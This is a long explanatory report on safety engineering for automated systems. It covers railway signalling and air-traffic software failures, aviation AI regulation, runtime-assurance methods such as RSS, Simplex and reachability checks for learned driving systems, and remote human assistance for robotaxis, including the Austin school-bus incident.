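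The supplier, Ansaldo STS, never wrote down that the display needed its own data path, and later checks did not reveal the omission. Much of the safety paperwork came from a French high-speed line that was still in development. Engineers there later moved the restrictions to memory that survives a restart, which happened to remove the weakness. An independent assessor on the Welsh project asked for evidence about the French version but closed the query before the French line opened, and so did not take account of the change.

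Drivers' memory was also a less reliable backup than the rules required. Drivers receive weekly notices of temporary restrictions and must report any that are missing from their screens, but the first three drivers reported nothing. RAIB suggests that staff may rely so heavily on the screen that it overrides what they remember from the notices.

The cause of the server's failure remains uncertain. RAIB considers a corrupted database the most likely explanation, but staff deleted the database and lost the event log while restoring service. The signalling centre has since introduced a check that uses a separate data logger, so staff can see the restrictions without relying on the display. Stewart (2024) reports in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* that ORR, the rail regulator, closed the last two of RAIB's five recommendations in March 2024, more than six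 years after the incident.

### One flight plan and two identical systems

On 28 August 2023, a single valid flight plan shut down both the main and the backup flight-planning systems of NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider. This failure did not involve machine learning either. The most detailed account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) commissioned from an outside panel.

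The flight was going from Los Angeles to Paris. A European system had added waypoints (named positions along the route) to the flight plan, and the NATS software had to work out which part of the route lay in UK airspace. It found the entry point, then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates were not in that plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, did appear there but referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

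The software calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. The program treated this as a critical error and shut itself down to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup system took over, processed the same flight plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The two systems had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in different rooms, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The separation protects against a broken component or a power failure, but not against a design error that both systems share.

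NATS uses different software for the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar. It told the panel that developing and testing separate backup software for its other systems would be expensive, and neither NATS nor its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, knew of any air traffic provider that did this for flight plans. A cheaper precaution would be to stop the backup from processing an input that has just shut down the main system. The supplier agreed, in hindsight, that the design should have included this.

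Restarting the systems did not help because the faulty flight plan was still at the front of the queue in the message switch that delivered the plans. Each time the connection came back, the switch resent the plan and the software shut down again. The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site, and NATS did not contact the supplier until more than four hours after the failure. The supplier estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

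NATS had reasons for not letting the program set the plan aside and continue with the others. The program could not determine whether one plan was bad or many were, so continuing might have sent wrong data to controllers. The supplier added that later messages can amend earlier ones, so a missing plan could corrupt what follows. The panel still concluded that the system should have been able to quarantine such data. One compromise would be to set aside the first bad plan for a person to examine and shut down only if several more fail within a short time.

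In June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version of the software would have sent this plan to staff for manual processing and kept running, which strengthens the panel's view. The supplier largely rewrote the program in 2021, and the new version lacked the check that would have done this. The CAA had not audited the change because it seemed unlikely to introduce significant safety risks. NATS had processed more than 15 million plans without this problem, but a long record is weak evidence of how software will handle an input that has never occurred, especially when the software has changed in the meantime.

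### What manual backup can carry

With both systems down, NATS staff entered flight data by hand. They could process about 60 plans an hour, while the software handled around 800 in a busy hour. Automatic processing was down from 8:32 am to 2:27 pm, long enough for staff to process about 350 plans by hand, or for the software to process about 4,700 at its busy-hour rate.

At first the shortage had little visible effect, because the system held flight data for the next four hours. That data slowly became outdated as aircraft changed speed, height or route, so staff used most of their limited capacity to update flights already in the air. NATS and Eurocontrol, which manages traffic flow across Europe, limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11 am and 30 an hour from 1 pm. The last restrictions ended at 6:03 pm.

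The review found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure, so the shutdown protected safety, but it also disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million. On the Cambrian line, by contrast, the trains kept running without a protection that people at the crossings depended on.

More staff could have kept more flights moving, but the panel accepted that full manual backup was not justified. NATS estimated that about 200 extra people, working in shifts through the busiest seven months, could provide 80% of the software's capacity for £10.75 million a year. Judged only by the cost of the 2023 failure, this would pay for itself if it prevented one such event every seven to nine years. But NATS expected so much typing to introduce errors that would create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel recommended looking for smaller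 improvements that would delay or reduce flight restrictions.

A manual fallback therefore needs a way to reduce demand. Air traffic control can hold aircraft on the ground before they join the queue. In the December blackout, Waymo's cars also sent more requests than its remote assistants could handle, but many of those cars were already in traffic. An operator can measure its manual capacity in advance by having staff run the service by hand for an hour and counting how much they process.

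### Rules for machine learning in aviation and rail

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for machine learning. It published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the standards to particular fields of aviation. The work may affect the regulation on air traffic management, according to its EASA terms of reference.

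EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems cooperate with one. At Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, the human user may be remote or absent. The 2025 proposal covers only the first two levels, so a learned protection layer that acted without a person would fall outside it. Draft guidance from June 2026 extends the discussion to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, the method behind many experimental traffic-light controllers. The guidance is not binding, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

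Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA intends at first to limit how critical a function AI may perform, and to exclude systems that keep learning in service from safety-related uses. A model with fixed parameters responds to the same input in flight as it did in testing, but it can still fail when conditions differ from those in its training data.

In a paper submitted to an international aviation meeting in 2026, EASA explains why the usual methods of assuring software are not enough for learned models. Engineers normally break a requirement down into smaller ones until each piece of code has a stated purpose. A learned model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data, so such requirements may not describe that behaviour fully. The method can fail for conventional software too. The Cambrian designers left out a vital requirement, but investigators could later identify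 it and the part of the program it concerned. In a learned model, an error may not correspond to any single part.

Some learned systems may be installed in aircraft before the general rules are complete, because EASA can assess individual products under special conditions. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. EASA's rules would not automatically apply to NATS, because the UK has left the agency.

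The EU AI Act's obligations for AI safety components in products under sector-specific EU law apply from 2 August 2028. For railways, aviation and motor vehicles, however, most of these obligations have to come through each sector's own legislation, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

A learned interlocking would be hard to fit into the established rail software process, in which engineers trace code back to written requirements. A learned traffic management system is easier to accept because the interlocking can still block a dangerous route. However, the traffic management system could cause serious delays, so its operator would need a simpler timetable or enough signallers to take over.

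## Can a simple safety check contain a learned driving system?

A railway interlocking can contain a learned traffic management system because the list of conflicting routes is fixed and a train without a route can wait where it is. Neither condition holds for a car, since the vehicles it could hit change from second to second and stopping may be dangerous.

Runtime assurance aims to give a car a similar protection layer. An unverified controller does the driving, a monitor checks each planned action, and a verified fallback takes over before the car reaches a situation it cannot escape. Engineers then need proofs only for the monitor and the fallback. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned systems that turn sensor data into driving plans, finds that most published work on them reports better benchmark scores but provides no formal guarantee. The survey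 predicts that practical versions will need runtime checks of this kind.

### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which runs a high-performance controller alongside a simple, conservative one. The conservative controller can be as simple as a single fixed manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which uses a roll and a pull-up to prevent aircraft from flying into the ground.

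A fallback controller is useful only if it takes over in time. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a recovery region, the set of states from which the conservative controller can always regain control and stay safe. The system switches to this controller at the boundary of that region, which may be far from the danger.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 20 metres a second, and its fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. The car covers 10 metres during the delay and 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking, so at this speed the recovery region ends 60 metres from the lorry. A monitor that checked only for collisions within the next two seconds would switch to the fallback at 40 metres. After the delay, the car would have 30 metres left for braking and would hit the lorry at about 12.6 metres a second (45 km/h), even though the fallback worked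 as designed.

Switching too early also reduces performance, because the conservative controller then drives when the better one could have. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the design of the switching logic the key challenge in building a Simplex system.

Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the fallback. Some require extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switch, while others require no advance proof about the fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevented collisions. A car's fallback could therefore also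 be a learned controller, if the monitor verifies each escape plan before the car relies on it.

### A safe following distance

The monitor needs a definition of "safe" that a computer can evaluate many times a second. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper came from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance technology. RSS is based on the legal duty to take reasonable care, and it turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

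For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at most at a during the response time and then brakes at least at b. The front car brakes at most at B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

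The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

For example, suppose one car is following another, both at 20 metres a second. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. The gap needed to avoid a collision is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

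When the gap becomes too small, RSS gives the rear car the response time ρ to react, after which it must brake at a rate of at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not set off. The proof is that a collision can happen only after the gap has become unsafe, and the formula leaves just enough room for the required braking to prevent one. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies the next time it shrinks. With several vehicles nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the lowest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to confirm that the model rules out collisions along the direction of travel.

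The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. At 10 metres per second squared, the front car in the example stops in 5 metres less distance, and the rear car could hit it at about 23 km/h. A designer can choose a larger B, but this requires a larger gap. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe gap would be 65.4 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane's capacity would then fall from about 1,600 cars an hour to about 1,000.

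Braking power is uncertain too. On an icy road where the rear car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, its braking distance doubles to about 110 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet or icy roads, but the car must then detect the ice. They want regulators to set the values, because each one determines how much risk drivers may accept for everyone.

### Limiting how fast a margin shrinks

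A control barrier function restricts each command a little at a time, with no sudden change of controller. It uses a safety margin h, which is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of danger. In its simplest form, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it remains. When none remains, it may not shrink at all, so a car that starts with a positive margin cannot cross into danger as long as it can always find a command that meets the condition.

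In the example of the stationary lorry, a suitable margin is the distance that would remain between the car and the lorry if the car immediately braked to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. This is h = D − v²/8, where D is the current distance to the lorry and v is the car's speed. With γ set at 0.5 per second and no delay in the brakes, the condition limits the car's acceleration to 4 × (0.5h/v − 1). At 20 metres a second and 90 metres from the lorry, the margin is 40 metres and the limit is zero, so the car may hold its speed but not increase it. If it is still travelling at 20 metres a second when it is 60 metres away, it must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more, and at 50 metres it must brake at the full 4.

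The choice of margin matters as much as the condition. If the designer used the plain distance D as the margin, the same condition would allow the car to travel at 20 metres a second when it is 40 metres from the lorry, too close to stop in time. For this reason, *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) discusses the limits of a machine's motors and brakes separately. It also applies the method to car safety systems and to a robot that walks across stepping stones.

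### Preparing for every lawful movement

Reachability analysis computes every position a vehicle could occupy at each future moment. A planner usually prepares for what other road users will most likely do. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff use reachability analysis to check each plan against everything other road users could physically and lawfully do.

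These sets of positions grow quickly. If another car is moving at 10 metres a second and can brake or accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch of road after one second. After two seconds, the stretch is 20 metres long. Any plan for the next ten seconds would probably cross one of these stretches. A monitor that rejected every such plan would leave the car unable to drive.

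Pek and Althoff therefore verify only the beginning of a plan. Their software finds the last moment at which the car could still brake or swerve to safety, and attaches an escape route that starts then. The car may carry out the plan only if both the beginning and the escape route pass the check. While the car drives, the software tries to verify a newer plan with a later escape route. If that fails, the car continues on the old plan and takes the old escape route where it begins. A car that starts from a standstill always has a verified escape route, because it keeps each one until the software has verified another.

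Pek and Althoff tested the method in 127 experiments with a BMW. In one, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and steered from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 metres a second towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the safety layer stopped it just short of it. In another, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that had cut in and braked. The checks took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in the three experiments they describe in detail. These results support the central claim of runtime assurance, because the car's safety did not depend on the planner's quality.

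Another concern is how often the layer would interfere with good driving in real traffic. On one afternoon in March 2019, Pek and Althoff recorded four human-driven trips along a 17-kilometre route to Munich. They later ran the software on the recordings, treating the driver's current input as the plan to verify. In the drive with the most interventions, the software would have intervened at 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%).

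Pek and Althoff examined all 101 by hand and judged 47 justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. They judged the other 54 needless. In 33 of these, the software had no information about right of way, so it allowed for the other driver moving when that driver would have had to wait. In 14, the program that computes escapes failed to find one, probably because of numerical errors. The last seven came from a single event, when a vehicle ahead turned into a parking area that was not on the map and the software assumed the vehicle could then go anywhere.

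The checks were roughly a quarter of a second apart, so the needless interventions add up to about 13 seconds of driving. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. This is a small disruption, and it comes from the worst of the four drives. But the test is weak evidence of how often the layer would interfere with a learned driver, whose mistakes may differ from a person's. The recorded traffic also could not react to the braking.

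*SanDRA* (2025) applies the method to a learned system, using reachability analysis to check driving decisions proposed by a large language model. The check guarantees that the car avoids collisions as long as other road users follow the assumed traffic rules and movement models.

### Checks around a learned driver

In reinforcement learning, a protection layer of this kind is called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield placed before the learner, which gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, and one placed after the learner, which replaces an action only if it is unsafe. Both let a program learn by trial and error without trying the most dangerous actions. But engineers first need a simplified model of the environment that a computer can use to work out which actions are safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates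 this step for small grid worlds with lava and a pursuer as hazards. The software assumes the pursuer always makes the worst possible move, and it computes the shield once, before training. A city street has far more possible states than a grid, so a shield for driving has to leave out most of them.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule-based guard in more realistic surroundings. The guard sits between an existing learned driver, TFv6, and the controls of a simulated car. Its five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance similar to the one in RSS. Each rule limits throttle, braking or steering, and the guard replaces any command outside the limits with the nearest one inside them.

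The test used 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair had the same road and hazard, but one used objects and layouts that a driver would encounter in training, and the other used unfamiliar ones. The guarded car drove each pair three times.

| Result (% of routes) | TFv6 alone | TFv6 with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, familiar scenes | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| Successful, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7 | 81.3 |
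| Pedestrian collisions | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Vehicle collisions | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 15.0 | 7.7 |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3 | 92.0 |

In unfamiliar scenes, the guard prevented about a third of the failures without retraining. Part of the gain came from radar, which can detect a solid object that the network does not recognise. In one case, the learned driver accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the car. The evidence on vehicle collisions is weak because the difference is about four runs in 300. The figures for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard, so small differences between the two sets of runs could also have affected the comparison.

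The guard made the car somewhat worse at familiar driving. On Bench2Drive, a second set of simulated routes with more familiar situations, success fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so about five times as many routes failed. On the main test, the guard would raise the overall success rate only if more than about 9% of routes contained unfamiliar scenes. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reply that such scores treat a cautious stop too much like a collision. They are right that a late arrival is better than an injured pedestrian, but a stopped robotaxi can also delay an ambulance, which the simulator does not count.

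Rules can also help at low speed. In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added hand-written rules to a learned parking system. Successful attempts rose from 327 to 375 out of 384. The rules relied on the car's exact position in the simulator and on thresholds tuned for a single car park, so they could not be used unchanged in a real car.

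Companies have built similar designs into road vehicles but have published less about the results. NVIDIA describes a Mercedes-Benz CLA in which a conventional safety system runs in parallel with an end-to-end learned one. The car won a safety award from Euro NCAP, which rates whole vehicles, so the award does not show how much the conventional system contributed. Waymo has not published how often its validation layer rejects a path, or how often a rejection prevents a collision.

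### What the guarantee depends on

A proof that a car will not hit an obstacle is useless if the car fails to detect the obstacle. Pek and Althoff assume that sensors detect everything as soon as it comes into view. Smaller errors matter too. In the RSS example, if the car measures the speed of the vehicle ahead as 22 metres a second when it is 20, the calculated safe gap is more than 5 metres too short. The monitor then reports a safe distance when the car is already too close.

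Another weakness of the simulated guard is that, apart from the radar data, most of its information comes from the neural network it checks. Both can therefore miss the same object, a common-cause failure like the one on the Cambrian line.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that perception is a separate problem, which designers can solve by giving the car at least two independent ways to detect each object. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns, however, that learned components often share design faults, and it applies the Simplex idea to perception itself. For instance, a car could compare a learned detector with a simpler program that looks only for solid objects in laser measurements, though heavy rain might degrade both.

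Assumptions about other people are harder to remove. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other road users to follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee also covers only lawful behaviour. Their software can adjust when it observes someone breaking a rule. In their experiments, the software assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres a second. A child running at 4 metres a second would leave the predicted area almost at once. Althoff and Dolan (2014) had already stated in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* that the guarantee covers only the behaviours and uncertainties in the model.

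The defence is that no car can be safe against everything. A car surrounded by motorway traffic cannot escape if another car swerves into it, and the only way to rule that out is not to drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident. Pek and Althoff add that if a collision happens, the company can show that someone else broke the rules. This is a reasonable basis for assigning blame, but a passenger's risk of injury depends on all collisions, including those other people cause.

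The guard also needs a safe state to bring the car to. In one simulated case, the learned driver planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard found no acceptable way forward and stopped the car. The simulator recorded a timeout, but on a real road the stopped car might have blocked traffic. The guard can only slow the car or limit its steering, so it cannot find a better route. *AutoAgent0* (2026) addresses this by generating a recovery plan when no proposal passes its checks. This gives the car more options, but the check must then catch errors in the recovery plan too.

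### Rules that nobody wrote

None of these distance checks would have detected that an empty lane was closed. RSS calculates a gap to the vehicle ahead, so it sets no limit when there is no vehicle. Reachability analysis treats an empty lane as space to swerve into, so the fallback itself could steer a car between the cones. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, and a check that considered only collisions could have approved their paths until workers or vehicles came into range.

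A road can be closed even when no solid object is in the car's way. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing runtime checks mainly test for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for manoeuvres that the vehicle cannot complete. The paper proposes also testing whether a high-level command would take the vehicle into a restricted region. This works well for closures marked on a map. If a crew has just put down cones, however, the car must first recognise that they close the lane, and the learned system may get that wrong.

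Some other monitors use the novelty scores also used to detect unfamiliar scenes. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors models that describe their intended manoeuvre in words before producing a path, and checks that the path matches the description. This could catch a model that describes a stop but produces a path that continues. It would not catch a model that described the closed lane as open and then drove into it, because the description and the path would match.

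Patiño Idarraga and colleagues point out that engineers can add rules for further hazards by the same procedure. Each rule makes the car safer against one more kind of mistake, but someone has to think of the hazard first, and a larger set of rules is harder to verify. A defender of the distance check can also accept that it should prevent rear-end collisions and leave closed lanes to other defences. Railway interlockings are similarly limited. They do not detect fallen trees, but railways are still much safer with them. The evidence can support this claim about the distance check, which is much narrower than the claim that the check contains the learned driver.

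### The cost of braking for nothing

Strict checks can create danger as well as delay. Suppose a needless intervention slows a car by 30%, from 20 to 14 metres a second, and the driver behind slows by the same amount 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by 6 × 1.5 = 9 metres, which is enough to cause a collision if the driver was following 8 metres behind, though not at 20 metres. Under RSS, the driver behind would be responsible for following too closely, even though the automated car's needless intervention triggered the collision.

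Pek and Althoff reply that the needless interventions were so short that passengers would hardly have noticed them. Most also had causes that engineers can fix, such as the missing rules on right of way. In a fleet, however, a parking area missing from the map may make every car with that map brake at the same entrance. An operator that notices the pattern can fix the problem for all the cars by adding the parking area to the map.

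## What can remote human helpers correct, and what can they get wrong?

A distance check cannot show that a row of cones closes a lane, but a person looking at the camera images can usually tell. Remote assistants can make that judgement, but how much they can correct depends on which questions the software sends them and how it uses their answers.

### From question to answer

Seven US companies described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Waymo wrote that its assistants answer questions from cars rather than monitoring particular ones. A car sends a question when a situation is ambiguous, sometimes even if the software could proceed confidently, and the question goes to an available assistant certified for that type of request. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, while others ask for a path around an obstacle.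 A reply takes seconds on average, and in most cases the software resolves the question before anyone answers.

Assistants at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, get camera video, as Waymo's do, along with sound from the car's microphones and a view of the software's planned actions. Motional's assistants cannot see inside the cabin. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, it stops and sends the assistant a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or replace it with another, such as two lane changes to get past a blockage. May Mobility's assistants can expand what the car is allowed to do by approving moves outside its pre-approved driving behaviour.

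The companies all say that the software would reject dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, writes in its letter that a truck follows a suggestion only when it can do so safely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody replies, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

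Remote assistance works only if the software detects that it needs help. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not request it. The car must also wait for a response when moving could cause harm. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a now-closed General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. Koopman notes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that the car sent a crash alert to its operations centre but began to pull over without waiting for a response.

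A Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica, California, stopped in its lane almost immediately. An assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The student reported minor injuries. But Waymo says in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision even if no assistant has confirmed it. Preventing another accident like Cruise's may therefore depend on whether the software detects that someone is under the car.

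### Remote driving and roadside retrieval

If advice is not enough, a distant person can drive the vehicle, or someone can go and fetch it.

| Method | Who moves the vehicle | What it can resolve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | The driving software, using advice | A scene the software cannot interpret | Wrong advice can mislead the software |
| Remote driving | A distant person | A working vehicle whose software cannot proceed | Video and commands arrive late |
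| Roadside retrieval | A person at the vehicle, or a tow truck | A vehicle with no connection or no power | Help has to travel through traffic |

Of the seven companies, only Tesla permits remote driving. In its letter, Tesla describes it as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. An assistant can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

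Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A remote assistant can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the traffic lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training. The company does not call it remote driving, though the assistant has much more influence over the car's movement than when answering a question from the car.

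The low speed limits make sense because of communication delay. Motional's video takes about 300 milliseconds to reach an assistant, and the reply takes 80 milliseconds. With the same delays, a remotely driven car would travel 1.7 metres at 10 mph, or 6.8 metres at 40 mph, before it could respond to a new hazard, even if the driver reacted instantly.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The weather was clear, and the road had no central divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account.

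Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, which Texas law forbids, but there was no crash.

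The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. It expected its investigation of this and similar incidents in Austin to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. NHTSA also opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations in November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

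The car had correctly stopped, but it set off again after the remote assistant wrongly answered "No". The NTSB has not published what the assistant saw or why they gave that answer, but the question left room for error because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could mean that either was false. An assistant who could not see any flashing lights might also choose "No" when the accurate answer was "I can't tell". The preliminary account does not mention whether the assistant had that option.

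The view may also have been poor. The stop arms were on the side of the bus facing the Waymo car, but vehicles in the lane between the bus and the car could have briefly hidden them. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a quick look could miss them. Waymo's assistants can rewind the video, which would help with both problems, but only if the assistant took the time.

The software can reject advice, but that offers little protection in such a case. When an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the software can check the path against an object it has detected. In Austin, the car had requested the same fact that the software would have needed to reject the answer.

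Suppose the software estimates an 80% chance that a bus has active signals, and assistants answer wrongly 2% of the time in either case. Out of 1,000 such scenes, 800 buses have active signals, and assistants wrongly answer "No" for 16 of them. The other 200 buses do not, and assistants correctly answer "No" for 196. So 16 of the 212 cars that receive a "No", or about 7.5%, drive past a bus with its signals active, even though the assistants are right 98% of the time.

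Requiring a second assistant to agree would reduce this to about 0.2% if their mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same obscured picture might well make the same mistake. Another option is to ask about the bus and its signals separately, allow "can't tell" as an answer, and keep the car stopped unless both the assistant and the software find the signals inactive. Some cars would wait needlessly behind a parked bus, but that is minor compared with hitting a child.

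### What seven companies disclosed

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) compares the companies' answers to 14 questions Markey asked about their remote assistance. It includes some answers they gave in later correspondence.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay (milliseconds) | US driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | Yes |
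| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | Yes |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from vehicle, 80 to vehicle | Yes, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Yes |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Yes |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 in US, 250 abroad | Not for overseas staff |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | Yes |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office considers this an unprecedented safety risk because road rules differ between countries. Waymo responds that it trains these assistants in local US rules and gives the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, only to staff in the United States.

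Markey's office also warns that long delays could make advice outdated, and suggests that a slow connection may have contributed to the Austin event. This seems unlikely, because the assistant was in Michigan, where Waymo reports a median delay of 150 milliseconds, and the bus stood still with its stop arms out for much longer than that. For a stopped car, the total time from question to answer matters more than the transmission delay. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" does not measure the worst case, and in the December blackout a backlog of requests made some cars wait much longer.

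No company disclosed how often its vehicles need help. Waymo and Tesla cited trade secrets, and Nuro cited security and privacy as well. May Mobility argued that its rate changes quickly and that companies count sessions differently, so the numbers could mislead. Aurora said only that the frequency varies, but offered a private briefing. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These percentages show that the type of help changed, but they don't show whether the amount did.

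Waymo added that the raw number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve most of them without an answer. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the driving plan. A company could publish that figure, which would exclude the requests the software resolved by itself.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports more than 400,000 rides a week. With about 70 assistants on duty around the clock, the company has roughly 706,000 minutes of their time a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride. This is an upper limit on the help given during an average ride, because it includes idle time and cleanliness checks. The average ride therefore involves little human help, though the average does not measure how important that help is when a car needs it.

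### How well people judge a distant scene

Koopman (2026) lists five steps that must all succeed for remote assistance to resolve an unusual case safely. The software has to recognise the case and reduce the risk, then call for help over a reliable connection. A skilled assistant must be free, understand the scene, and either have the authority to act or pass the problem to someone who does. If each step independently succeeded 98% of the time, the whole process would succeed only about 90% of the time.

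Situation awareness is psychologists' term for understanding a scene, including what is happening and what could happen next. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that it differs significantly for someone who is not in the vehicle, and that industry standards should account for this.

In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) showed ten people eight videos of driving on four types of road. When each video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what might happen next. The researchers avoided fixed questions to find out what people notice for themselves. Unlike a "No" answer, a free description can reveal that a viewer has overlooked a stop arm. However, ten people are too few for a reliable estimate of how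 often trained assistants make mistakes.

Extra work slows remote assistants down. In an experiment reported in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), participants resolved routine requests at a prototype workstation while also doing a second task. They took longer to complete requests because of the second task, but it did not significantly affect how quickly they first reacted. A company that measured only how fast its staff picked up requests would therefore miss this delay. Participants also reported a higher workload when the second task was harder.

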